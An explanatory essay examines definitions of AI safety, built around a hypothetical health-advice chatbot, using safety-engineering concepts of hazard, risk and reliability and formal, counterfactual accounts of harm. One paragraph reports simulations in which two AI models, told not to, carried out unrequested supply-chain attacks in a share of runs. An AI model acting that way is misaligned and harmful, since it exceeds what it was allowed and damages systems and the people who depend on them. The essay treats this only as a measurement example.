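# Defining AI safety as the reliable absence of serious harm

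## Harm, severity, risk and reliability

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People in the field have no agreed test for when a system counts as safe. At a US National Science Foundation workshop in February 2025, one working group had the job of defining the word. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), lists several meanings and states that no single concise definition exists.

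One simple candidate definition is that an AI system is safe if it reliably causes no serious harm to the people who interact with it, and unsafe if it reliably causes such harm. Much of its appeal is that it is close to ordinary speech, but it leaves open what counts as harm, when a system has caused it and to whom, how bad a harm must be to count as serious, and how rare it must be for "reliably" to hold. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond point out in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* that safety is easier to define for aircraft. A safe aircraft reaches its destination, keeps its passengers unharmed and doesn't hurt the environment. AI systems can hurt people in too many different ways for a similarly short list.

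Suppose a company runs a chatbot that gives health advice and holds 10 million conversations a day. The chatbot wastes the user's time in 1 conversation in 50 and contributes to a serious injury in 1 in a million. These figures are invented, but current AI systems do sometimes give misleading medical advice, and no combination of current methods eliminates such failures entirely, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that international review.

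### Hazard, harm and exposure

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering, the discipline behind the safety rules for machinery, chemical plants and aircraft. Its common reference is Guide 51, a short document that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish for people who draft technical standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazard leads to harm only if somebody is exposed to it (a "hazardous situation") and an event that can cause harm then occurs (a "hazardous event").

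For the chatbot, a tendency to misstate drug doses is a hazard. A parent who asks how much of a painkiller a toddler can take is in a hazardous situation. A wrong answer is the hazardous event. Harm follows only if the parent acts on the answer before learning the right dose from a pharmacist or the label on the bottle.

Harm has a fairly narrow meaning in this tradition. The first edition of ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) covered physical injury and damage to health or property, and by 2014 the list also included the environment. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) notes that engineers have lately added psychological damage, and that some writers on AI want to go much further and include discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli leaves open whether those belong under safety or under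 the broader heading of responsible AI, but wants engineers to consider them either way.

A definition of safety for AI systems needs a notion of harm wide enough to leave that argument open. In the wide sense, harm is a setback to someone's interests, measured against a baseline, which is the state one compares the outcome with to decide whether the person is worse off. An hour lost to useless advice and a damaged kidney are then both harms, but they differ in severity, which is how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it. A definition of safety that mentions "serious" harm draws a line somewhere on that scale, with death and lasting injury above it and minor harms, such as short annoyances or small losses of time, below it.

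An exposure is one occasion on which a system could cause harm, such as a conversation, a mile driven or an hour of operation. Counts of accidents mean little without a fixed unit of exposure. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) illustrate this in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* with a criterion from the sociology of organisations, under which an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically some tens of thousands of times and did not. A dangerous operation could in principle fail at any second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with a fatal accident every day would meet this criterion. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common period. On that measure, landing on aircraft carriers, often cited as an example of high reliability, has a relatively high accident rate. The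 chatbot's figures are rates per conversation, and its rates per user or per day would be different.

### Risk

Risk puts the probability of a harm together with its severity. The oldest way of doing so is to multiply them. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this to a paper of 1711 by the mathematician De Moivre, who defined risk as an expected value, and most engineering notions of risk descend from his. For a single kind of harm with probability *p* per exposure and severity *s*, the risk per exposure is

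R = p × s

and for several kinds of harm one adds up the products.

ISO/IEC are less specific, calling risk a "combination" of probability and severity. They divide the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. A designer can work on each of these. The chatbot's operator could reduce exposure by having it decline questions about doses. Better training could make wrong answers rarer. A notice telling users to check with a pharmacist gives them a chance to catch the mistake. The guide puts design changes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, since users might not follow it. By that ranking the pharmacist notice, though the cheapest of the three measures, is the weakest.

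Multiplying severity by probability can make a minor harm and a serious one count as equal risks. An annoyance of severity 1 that occurs once in 100 uses and an injury of severity 10,000 that occurs once in a million uses both have an expected harm of 0.01. A definition of safety based only on this product would have to treat them alike. A definition based on serious harm and reliability keeps the two factors separate. Severity determines whether a harm counts, and frequency matters only for the harms that do.

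Both approaches need a probability, which is often hard to estimate for AI systems. The "1 in a million" in the chatbot example was invented. Hansson (2006) stresses in *Safe Design* that engineers also have to design against hazards to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Habli thinks this problem is especially bad for general-purpose models. For a system with one narrow job, an engineer can name a hazard, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and estimate what follows from it. Developers of general-purpose models often deliberately leave the purpose open, and a company that builds a product on such a model rarely has enough access to the model and its training data to make the estimate itself.

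### Reliability is a different property

Reliability, broadly, is how consistently a system does or avoids a stated thing over a stated set of exposures. Engineers usually mean something narrower, which Leveson (2011) defines in *Engineering a Safer World* as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Under this definition, a failure is always a failure to meet a requirement. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

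In this narrower sense, a system can be both unreliable and safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit develops a fault may fail every week, but each failure stops trains and delays passengers without harming anyone. Engineers call such a design fail-safe.

A system can also be reliable and unsafe. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably but occasionally releases toxic material into its surroundings. These releases can make neighbours ill even when no part has broken, because the plant is working as its owners intended and was not designed to protect the neighbours' health.

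A spacecraft can be lost even when every part works as specified, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software was specified to treat such signals as touchdown, so it shut off the descent engines while the craft was still above the surface, and the craft crashed. The designers had not foreseen how the legs and software would interact. Since both met their requirements, making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

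Einarsson and colleagues argue that AI's harms to society at large come more often from systems that function correctly than from coding errors or biased data. Their example is the social media feed that holds young people's attention for hours a day, roughly as its designers intended.

In the definition of a safe AI system, "reliably" refers only to avoiding serious harm. A health chatbot could be very reliable at answering questions and still injure people, and a chatbot that crashed twice an hour could be harmless. Leveson's warning is compatible with this usage. She objects to the hope that a system will automatically be safe if its components do their jobs, and the definition doesn't support that hope because it requires the system itself to avoid serious harm reliably.

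### Freedom from unacceptable risk

The standard engineering definition of safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, which uses risk in place of the word "reliably". Its classic source is William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Public safety*, an editorial on the book in *Physics Today*, Davis (1976) wrote that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety. Once they have reported the risks, the public or its representatives must decide whether those risks are acceptable, and calling something safe means announcing the decision that they are.

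The 1990 edition of Guide 51 gives the definition in exactly those words, taken from a 1986 ISO/IEC guide. It distinguishes evaluating a risk, which is an empirical, scientific activity, from judging safety, which depends on what a society is willing to accept, much as Lowrance did. ISO/IEC also state that "There can be no absolute safety."

By 2014 the wording had become freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", with a note that tolerable and acceptable mean the same. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, given society's current values. Under the guide, drafters should review the tolerable level, particularly when new technology or knowledge makes a further reduction affordable. A product can therefore stop being safe without changing, because better products have appeared. The guide remains the reference point, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment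 and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it.

Habli applies the definition to AI nearly unchanged, as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli considers acceptability a social matter, not a technical one, and it always raises the questions of who accepts the risk and what they get in return. The people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should therefore help decide whether it is acceptable.

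So the definition contains a value judgement in the word "unacceptable", as its proponents openly acknowledge. It can't be used to classify anything as safe or unsafe until somebody decides which risks are unacceptable. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, leaves the question of which risks are not tolerable to be settled case by case. In practice, engineers often have to make this judgement. *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety* (Rae, Megone and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a particularly hard part of engineers' work, complicated by contracts and organisational boundaries that don't match the boundaries of ethical responsibility.

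Defining a safe system as one that reliably causes no serious harm still requires value judgements about how severe a harm must be to count as serious and how rare such harms must be for the system to count as reliable. But the definition can make disagreements more specific. People who disagree about whether the chatbot's risk is "acceptable" may have trouble saying what they disagree about. If they instead discuss whether one serious injury in a million conversations is rare enough, they are at least considering the same number.

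### Safe systems, safe uses and the field of AI safety

A system can be safe in one place and unsafe in another. In an example from *Science of Safe AI*, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling water in the home of someone who needs assistance. The health chatbot might be safe in a clinic where a nurse reads every answer before a patient does, but unsafe as the only adviser to someone deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance. Asking whether a system is safe is therefore different from asking whether a particular use of it is safe, which is why Habli's definition mentions the "use" of AI.

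When people call a system safe or unsafe without naming a setting, it is reasonable to assume they mean across the uses its operator can reasonably foresee. ISO/IEC similarly require drafters of standards to consider a product's intended use, any misuse that is readily predictable from human behaviour, and users at greater risk because of their age, literacy, or physical or mental condition. Calling the chatbot safe then means claiming that it is safe across its foreseeable uses, which include questions about chest pain even if the terms of service prohibit them.

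"AI safety" is also the name of a research field. The definition in terms of reliability and serious harm applies to systems and their uses, and doesn't determine which research belongs to the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a common answer to that question, the Safety Conception, which says the field consists of research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes theoretical work on possible harms, empirical work to understand current systems, and empirical work to make them less harmful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda published in July 2026, starts with the assessment of risks, including the risk of losing control of AI systems, and then covers methods for building trustworthy, secure and reliable ones. A paper can fall within that agenda without making any chatbot safe, and a spelling checker can be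 safe even if no safety researcher has studied it.

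## The definitions of safe and unsafe, and the systems that are neither

Most other recent definitions of a safe AI system give a condition only for "safe" and count every other system as unsafe. The definition in terms of reliability and serious harm gives separate conditions for "safe" and "unsafe", so some quite dangerous systems are neither.

Two cases involving the health chatbot help to compare the proposals. In one, a user follows its incorrect advice about a dose and is seriously injured. In the other, a user loses an hour to useless advice. If a safe system is one that reliably causes no serious harm, the chatbot can still be safe if such injuries are rare enough. Lost hours don't affect whether it is safe, however many users lose one, because losing an hour isn't a serious harm.

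### Undue harm, human interests and unintended outcomes

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, calls an AI safe if its behaviour doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans, and perhaps other sentient beings. He includes "unduly" for two reasons. First, every action has countless later effects, some probably harmful, so an AI that had to avoid all harm might be unable to act. Second, he thinks a safe AI can cause certain harms, such as when all its options are harmful and it picks the most benign, or when it occasionally causes mild inconvenience on a small scale.

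By D'Alessandro's definition, a system can therefore be safe even if it wastes an hour of a user's time, as long as this is occasional and small in scale. But at the rates assumed for the chatbot, 200,000 conversations a day waste the user's time. That might be occasional for each user, but it isn't small in scale, and it's unclear from his wording whether it amounts to undue harm.

Whether an injury is undue depends on the circumstances. If the chatbot was advising someone far from any hospital and every option was dangerous, an injury that followed from the least dangerous one might not be undue. An injury caused by a misstated dose could not be excused this way. The word "endanger" also covers near misses, so a wrong answer that a parent catches in time could count against the chatbot even though nobody got hurt.

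Like "freedom from unacceptable risk", D'Alessandro's definition depends on a single contested word, "undue". He leaves it to engineers, regulators and ethicists to work out what that word means. His paper concentrates on extreme harms such as human extinction, and he thinks anyone would call an AI unsafe if it had a nontrivial chance of causing them.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests. Like "the reliable absence of serious harm", this definition requires reliability, but it doesn't distinguish serious harm from minor harm. Read strictly, it would rule out a system that predictably wasted an hour of people's time. Schwitzgebel doesn't seem to read it that strictly. His main example of a safe AI is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's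 novel *Klara and the Sun*, and he calls her safe despite one minor act of vandalism.

His definition is also about what a system would do if its interests conflicted with those of humans. Schwitzgebel argues that no person with proper self-respect is safe in this sense, because such a person would be willing to harm others if sufficiently oppressed. (He concludes that nobody should design AI systems with human-like moral standing to be safe.) So a person who never hurts anyone can fail Schwitzgebel's test, while probably passing a test based on the rate of serious harm. It's harder to say whether the chatbot passes his test, because misstating a dose is a mistake, and it's unclear whether a mistake is an act "against" anyone's interests.

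*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by whether anyone meant to cause the harm. It defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. One of its examples of a safety problem is a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data. If an attacker had tricked the chatbot into giving the same advice, it would be a security problem.

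This distinction is useful for deciding which specialists should work on a problem, but less useful for deciding whether a system is safe. Lin and colleagues describe a crash as a safety failure even when an attacker has hijacked the car, so an intentional attack can still end in unsafe behaviour. The user who takes the wrong dose is equally injured with or without an attack. Their definition also doesn't mention severity or frequency, so taken literally it counts one lost hour as an unintended harmful outcome. Their explanation of the definition is narrower, since they write of "reliably avoiding harmful outcomes" and call the field "survival-centric".

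### Comparisons with benefits and alternatives

Einarsson and colleagues list four things "safe" could mean for an AI system, without choosing among them. One is that the system doesn't harm humans. The other three are comparative: the system does more good than harm, does less harm than whatever it replaces, or has the potential to do less harm than that in the future.

Suppose the chatbot replaced a telephone line on which nurses' mistakes seriously injured 3 callers in a million. The chatbot injures 1 in a million, so it is safe if "safe" means safer than its predecessor. If the nurses had injured only 1 caller in 10 million, the same chatbot would be unsafe. This test helps a hospital choose between the two services, but a system can be safer than its predecessor without being safe. A treatment that kills 1 patient in 100 passes if the previous treatment killed 2 in 100. Doctors might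 be right to switch to it, but they would not tell their patients that it was safe. The test also cannot be applied to a system that replaces nothing.

Requiring more good than harm has a different problem, because benefits to some people can make up for serious harm to others. D'Alessandro considers an AI that kills five people in order to perfect a technology that would dramatically improve human life. This AI could easily do more good than harm, but he thinks it would be unsafe by many reasonable standards. He leaves open whether anyone should build it. His view seems closer to how people use the word "unsafe". Weighing good against harm also means that minor harms, such as the lost hour, count again.

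The potential to do less harm in the future is the least strict of the four, because almost any prototype has it, including one that is injuring people now.

### No loss in any foreseen state

At the other extreme, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, hold that a system that causes harm is unsafe no matter how well it performs. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common performance score for models that sort cases into categories. In their account, a safety claim is a claim that the system will avoid losses in every state of the system and its surroundings that the analysts foresee. A loss is an outcome that people have defined in advance as one to avoid.

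Kroll and colleagues distinguish this from risk management, which aims to keep the probability of a loss below some tolerable level. They illustrate the difference with site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their online services running. Engineers set an "error budget", an amount of failure they accept in advance, and can delay new features once a service exceeds it. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers can learn from how seriously these engineers take failure, but they don't regard the budget as a safety measure, because safety work aims to avoid losses entirely.

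By this standard, a definition that allows a safe chatbot to injure 1 user in a million describes managed risk rather than safety. The objection is serious because a company with an allowance for injuries may stop looking for ways to prevent those within it. Kroll and colleagues' approach keeps designers looking for dangerous states to remove, and it doesn't require them to estimate accident probabilities, which Leveson regards as unknowable.

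However, by their standard, a chatbot that injures 1 user in a million is unsafe, and so is one that injures every second user. Nobody can currently rule out misleading medical advice altogether, so every general health chatbot would be unsafe, and the label wouldn't help anyone choose between two of them. Also, an injury that happens in an unforeseen way doesn't contradict a claim about foreseen states, but the system is still unsafe by Kroll and colleagues' other statement because it has caused harm. They accept that evidence can refute a safety claim but can never establish it absolutely.

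The lost hour makes the chatbot unsafe only if someone has put lost time on the list of losses. Kroll and colleagues want that list to be open to democratic discussion. The choice of losses then largely determines which harms count, as a severity line does in the definition based on serious harm.

A system can also be safe because it is useless. A chatbot that answers every question with an apology will injure hardly anyone, and it passes every test above except the requirement to do more good than harm. The other definitions aren't flawed for allowing this, since "safe" doesn't mean "worth having", and a parked car is safe too. But the stricter a definition is about harm, the more attractive such a chatbot becomes to a developer who wants its system to be called safe.

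The definitions treat the two cases as follows.

| A system is safe if it... | One serious injury | One lost hour |
|---|---|---|
| reliably causes no serious harm | compatible with safety if such injuries are rare enough | irrelevant |
| doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans (D’Alessandro) | depends on whether the harm was undue | compatible with safety if occasional and small in scale |
| won't act against human interests, and people can rely on this (Schwitzgebel) | counts if the system acted against the user's interests; unclear for a mistake | same as for the injury |
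| avoids unintended harmful outcomes (Lin and colleagues) | counts if unintended | counts if unintended |
| does more good than harm (Einarsson and colleagues) | benefits can outweigh it | adds to the total harm |
| does less harm than what it replaces (Einarsson and colleagues) | compatible with safety if the old system did more harm | adds to the total harm |
| avoids losses in every foreseen state (Kroll and colleagues) | makes the system unsafe | makes the system unsafe only if lost time is a listed loss |

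### Contraries and contradictories

Only the definition based on serious harm requires an unsafe system to be reliably harmful. Logicians call its conditions for "safe" and "unsafe" contraries, meaning that they can't both be true but can both be false. "Safe" and "not safe" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true of any system. The difference is whether "not" comes before or after "reliably". For a bus, "reliably not on time" is the contrary of "reliably on time", and "not reliably on time" is the contradictory. Most buses that aren't reliably on time are late on some days and punctual on others.

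Let *h* be the rate of serious harm per exposure. The definition then needs two limits, a low one, *e*, and a high one, *u*:

- safe: *h* ≤ *e*
- intermediate: *e* < *h* < *u*
- unsafe: *h* ≥ *u*

Suppose that *e* is 1 in a million and *u* is 1 in 2, so that a system "reliably causes serious harm" if it does so at least half the time. A product that kills 1 user in 100 then has a death rate 10,000 times the limit for safety, but only a fiftieth of the threshold for being unsafe. It is an intermediate system, and its manufacturer could truthfully call it "not unsafe". Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is also intermediate, since the chance of death is 1 in 6.

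Setting *u* at 1 in 2 is already a lenient reading of "reliably". If the word is as demanding in the second half of the definition as in the first, an unsafe system must cause serious harm in all but 1 exposure in a million, and a product that killed 99 users in 100 would not count as unsafe. Setting *u* at 1 in 1,000 would count that product as unsafe, but it would abandon the ordinary meaning of "reliably", since people don't call a bus reliably late if it is late on 1 trip in 1,000.

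Real AI systems can have intermediate rates of harmful behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The targets were simulated, so these figures are rates of harmful action, not values of *h*. But if each such attack did serious harm, both models would fall between the two limits.

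An intermediate rate of harm can be an average over two very different groups. A drug might kill 1 patient in 100 because it is reliably deadly for the 1 in 100 who have a certain gene variant and harmless for everyone else. With a test for the variant, doctors could call the drug unsafe for patients who have it and safe for the rest. Without a test, a patient deciding whether to take the drug faces a 1 in 100 chance of death, and calling the drug "intermediate" doesn't help them decide.

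### Why a rare killer sounds unsafe

Almost anyone would call a product that kills 1 user in 100 unsafe. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie's work on generics suggests part of the reason. Generics are sentences such as "tigers have stripes", which describe a kind without specifying how many of its members fit the description. People accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" even though very few mosquitoes carry it, but they don't accept "books are paperbacks" even though many books are.

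Leslie's explanation is that people need far fewer examples when the feature is striking, and especially when it is dangerous. The other members of the kind must also be capable of having the feature, as uninfected mosquitoes are capable of carrying the virus. This is a sensible way to talk about dangers, because someone who accepted the sentence only once most mosquitoes were infected would learn about the virus too late.

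"This heater kills people" seems to work in the same way, and a few deaths are enough for people to accept it. If people call a heater unsafe on the same grounds, they need only believe that it has killed some users and could kill others, not that it kills reliably, or even often.

This extends Leslie's account, which is about generic sentences, not the word "unsafe", and the extension can't be the whole explanation. People accept the generic "planes crash", yet many of them still call flying safe. When they judge safety, they pay some attention to how often the harm occurs, which they can ignore when they accept a generic. Leslie's work helps explain why a grave danger doesn't have to be common for people to call something unsafe, but it doesn't show how rare the danger must be before they stop.

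### Repairing the definition of unsafe

The simplest repair is to define "unsafe" as "not safe". A system is then unsafe whenever *h* is above *e*, and *u* is no longer needed. The product that kills 1 user in 100 and the game of Russian roulette would both count as unsafe.

One drawback of these definitions is that "unsafe" covers systems with very different rates of harm. A chatbot that seriously injures 2 users in a million gets the same label as a machine that seriously injures half of its users. This seems acceptable, because people can state the rates when they need to distinguish such systems, and they can reserve "reliably harmful" for the machine. A regulator could also treat the two differently, for example by requiring a warning for the chatbot and a recall for the machine.

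The definition classifies a system by its actual rate of serious harm, not by the evidence about that rate. A company's product therefore wouldn't be labelled unsafe merely because nobody had yet shown it to be safe. An untested system is either safe or unsafe, but people don't yet know which.

A different repair keeps the original wording and applies "reliably" to a whole population. If each user of a product has a 1 in 100 chance of dying, nobody can predict which users will die, but the total is very predictable. The chance of at least one serious harm in *N* independent exposures is

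P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*N*

which for *h* = 1/100 and *N* = 1,000 is more than 99.99%. Among a million users there would be about 10,000 deaths, and the actual number would rarely differ from that by more than a few hundred. In this sense the product reliably causes deaths and is unsafe.

But the same reasoning applies to the health chatbot. It contributes to about 10 serious injuries a day, and if these are independent, a day without any would occur about once in 60 years. The chatbot would therefore be both safe and unsafe, because it reliably causes no serious harm in a given conversation but reliably causes some on a given day.

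Applying "reliably" to the population in both halves of the definition removes the contradiction but makes safety depend on how much a system is used. A clinic that ran an identical chatbot for 10,000 conversations a year would have about a 1% annual chance of a serious injury. The clinic's copy could count as safe and the original as unsafe, even though a patient would face the same risk in a conversation with either.

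Participants in the workshop behind Einarsson and colleagues' paper agreed that a system's scale matters as much as its direct impact on the people it harms. In the paper's example, putting more self-driving cars on the road increases the total harm if their accident rate stays the same. That total matters to an official deciding which industry to inspect first, but a passenger deciding whether to get into a car wants to know the risk of that journey, which doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. It seems better to report the expected number of injuries alongside the rate than to include that number in the definition of "unsafe".

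The remaining repair lowers the required rate of harm as severity rises. A system might count as unsafe if it causes a broken bone in 1 use in 10, or a death in 1 use in 10,000. This matches the way people talk about grave dangers. It also fits D'Alessandro's remark that a nontrivial chance of extinction is enough, since that chance can be well below 1 in 2. "Reliably causes extinction" could hardly describe a frequency, because extinction can only happen once.

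If the limit falls in exact proportion to severity, so that *u* = *c*/*s* for some constant *c*, then a system is unsafe when

*h* × *s* ≥ *c*

This is the traditional measure of risk, probability times severity, with *c* as the largest risk people will accept. So the repaired condition for "unsafe" is a version of "unacceptable risk" restricted to serious harms. The restriction still matters, because no number of lost hours can make a system unsafe. People who think a small chance of a catastrophe is worse than its probability times its severity could also make the limit on probability fall faster than severity rises.

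Adjusting *u* this way still leaves a gap between *e* and *u*, though a narrower one for the gravest harms. Defining "unsafe" as "not safe" and making *e* depend on severity works better. Every system is then either safe or unsafe, and a system that could kill has to meet a stricter limit than one that could break a bone.

Systems that cause several kinds of serious harm need one more rule. Suppose the limits are 10 lasting injuries and 1 death per million uses. A system that causes 9 lasting injuries and 0.9 deaths per million uses meets both limits, while one that causes no injuries and 1.1 deaths fails, although the first seems clearly worse. One fix is to add up the fraction of each limit that a system reaches and call the system unsafe if the total exceeds 1. The first system's total is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the second's is 1.1, so both are unsafe. But this rule treats ten lasting injuries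 as equivalent to one death, which people could reasonably dispute.

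## When a system has caused harm, and to whom

A system's rate of serious harm depends on which injuries are attributed to it. The health chatbot "contributes to" a serious injury in 1 conversation in a million, but "contributes to" is vague. To check that figure, someone would have to decide whether the chatbot caused each injury and what to compare each injured person's condition with.

### Being worse off than otherwise

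*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. Under this account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. If a parent gives a toddler too much painkiller because a chatbot misstated the dose, and the toddler would have been fine without the chatbot's answer, the answer harmed the toddler.

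The philosopher Ben Bradley thinks the counterexamples to this account seem fatal. He considers two problems very serious: preemption and failing to benefit. He proposes replacing the notion of harm with "more well-behaved notions".

Preemption occurs when one cause acts just before another that would have had the same result. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and the account implies that it didn't harm him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake when a rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. The drone clearly harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway.

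The chatbot's operator could use preemption as an excuse, arguing that the chatbot's answer made no difference because the parent would otherwise have found the same wrong dose on a web forum. If several chatbots gave the same wrong dose, every operator could argue this, and by that reasoning none of the chatbots would have harmed anyone.

On this account, too many failures to benefit count as harms. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, a company that could have launched a free health chatbot but didn't has harmed everyone the chatbot would have helped.

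### Adding a default

Beckers and colleagues address both problems with a definition of harm that compares the outcome with a default. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) summarise it in an appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees of safety, and guaranteeing that a system won't harm anyone requires a formal definition of harm. Halpern is an author of both papers.

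The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. One variable is the outcome for the person, and each possible outcome *o* has a utility *U*(*o*) between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The model also includes a default utility *d*, which represents what is normal or expected in the situation. An action *x* harmed the person if two conditions hold:

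1. The actual outcome *o* is worse than the default: *U*(*o*) < *d*.
2. There was an alternative action *x*′ such that doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than some better outcome *o*′: *U*(*o*) < *U*(*o*′).

Under the first condition, Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin has no reason to expect any, so the default is his life without them, and he is no worse off than that. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default would include clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects them.

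How well the second condition handles preemption depends on what "caused" means. Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple definition, in which *x* caused the outcome if *x*′ would have led to a different outcome, though they mention that the full definition is more complicated. The simple definition still gives the wrong answer about Batman, because he would have died with or without the heart attack.

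The full version, which Beckers and colleagues use, lets one change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, since he was already dead. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, the parent never got the dose from the forum. With that fact fixed, a correct answer from the chatbot would have left the toddler unharmed, so the chatbot's answer caused the overdose, whatever the forum would have told the parent.

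Failing to act can also be a cause under this definition, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. This matters for chatbots, which can fail a user by leaving something out. Beckers and colleagues also define a narrower notion, strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse.

### One conversation under two defaults

Suppose a user tells the chatbot that her calf has been sore and swollen for two days. She has a blood clot. The chatbot suggests some stretches and doesn't tell her to see a doctor. The clot travels to her lungs, and she survives with lasting damage, an outcome with a utility of 0.4. If the chatbot had told her to see a doctor, she would have gone and recovered almost completely, with a utility of 0.9. Without the chatbot, she would have waited and ended up with the same lung damage.

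The second condition holds because the chatbot suggested stretches rather than seeing a doctor, and this caused an outcome of 0.4 rather than 0.9. So whether the chatbot harmed her depends on the default.

| Default | *d* | Is 0.4 below *d*? | Did the chatbot harm her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice at all | 0.4 | No | No |
| Competent advice | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The verdict flips, although the conversation and the injury are the same.

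The verdict changes between the two defaults only because she would have waited anyway. If she had been about to call a doctor and the chatbot's answer had reassured her, she would have done better with no advice. Both defaults would then be 0.9, and the chatbot would have harmed her under either. The no-advice default therefore counts talking people out of getting help as harm, but not failing to help them.

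Both defaults in the table describe this particular user. Dalrymple and colleagues call the default the "expected" or "normal" utility, which could also mean how people with a sore calf usually fare. Most of them recover, so someone might set *d* at 0.95 even for a default with no advice, and her lung damage would then count as harm. Anyone who applies the definition also has to choose between these readings.

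Some researchers measure harm against what would have happened without the system's advice. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses a decision support system with the same expert working alone. By this measure, the system can cause harm only in cases that the expert would have got right alone. For example, a system that misses a tumour does no harm if the radiologist would have missed it without the system.

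Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a system that is better overall than humans at finding brain tumours, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the system's result with what a human would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about the default.

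A claim that a system is safe should state its default, because an operator could otherwise pick whichever default gives the lowest rate of harm. Suppose that in 7 of the chatbot's 10 serious injuries a day, it merely failed to recommend a doctor to someone who would have done nothing anyway. Its rate of serious harm is then 1 in a million under the competent-advice default but 0.3 in a million under the no-advice default. If the limit for safety were 0.5 in a million, the chatbot would be safe only under the no-advice default.

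The caddy and waiter examples suggest basing the default on what people have good reason to expect. A company that advertises health advice invites people to rely on it, so competent advice seems the right default for its chatbot. Nobody expects a spelling checker to comment on an email about a swollen leg, so its default should be no advice. A general-purpose chatbot falls somewhere between the two, probably closer to the health chatbot if many people use it for medical questions. The standard of competence also needs specifying, because a specialist would recognise some clots that a good nurse would miss.

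### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Richens and colleagues show that two treatments can have the same survival rate when only one of them harms patients. In their example, half of patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

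Treatment 1 kills nobody. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have survived untreated. To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues compare each patient's utility with what it would have been under a default action, in this case no treatment:

expected harm = the average of max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

The "max" means that patients who are better off than under the default count as zero, so their gains can't cancel other patients' losses. Expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the results are:

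| | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

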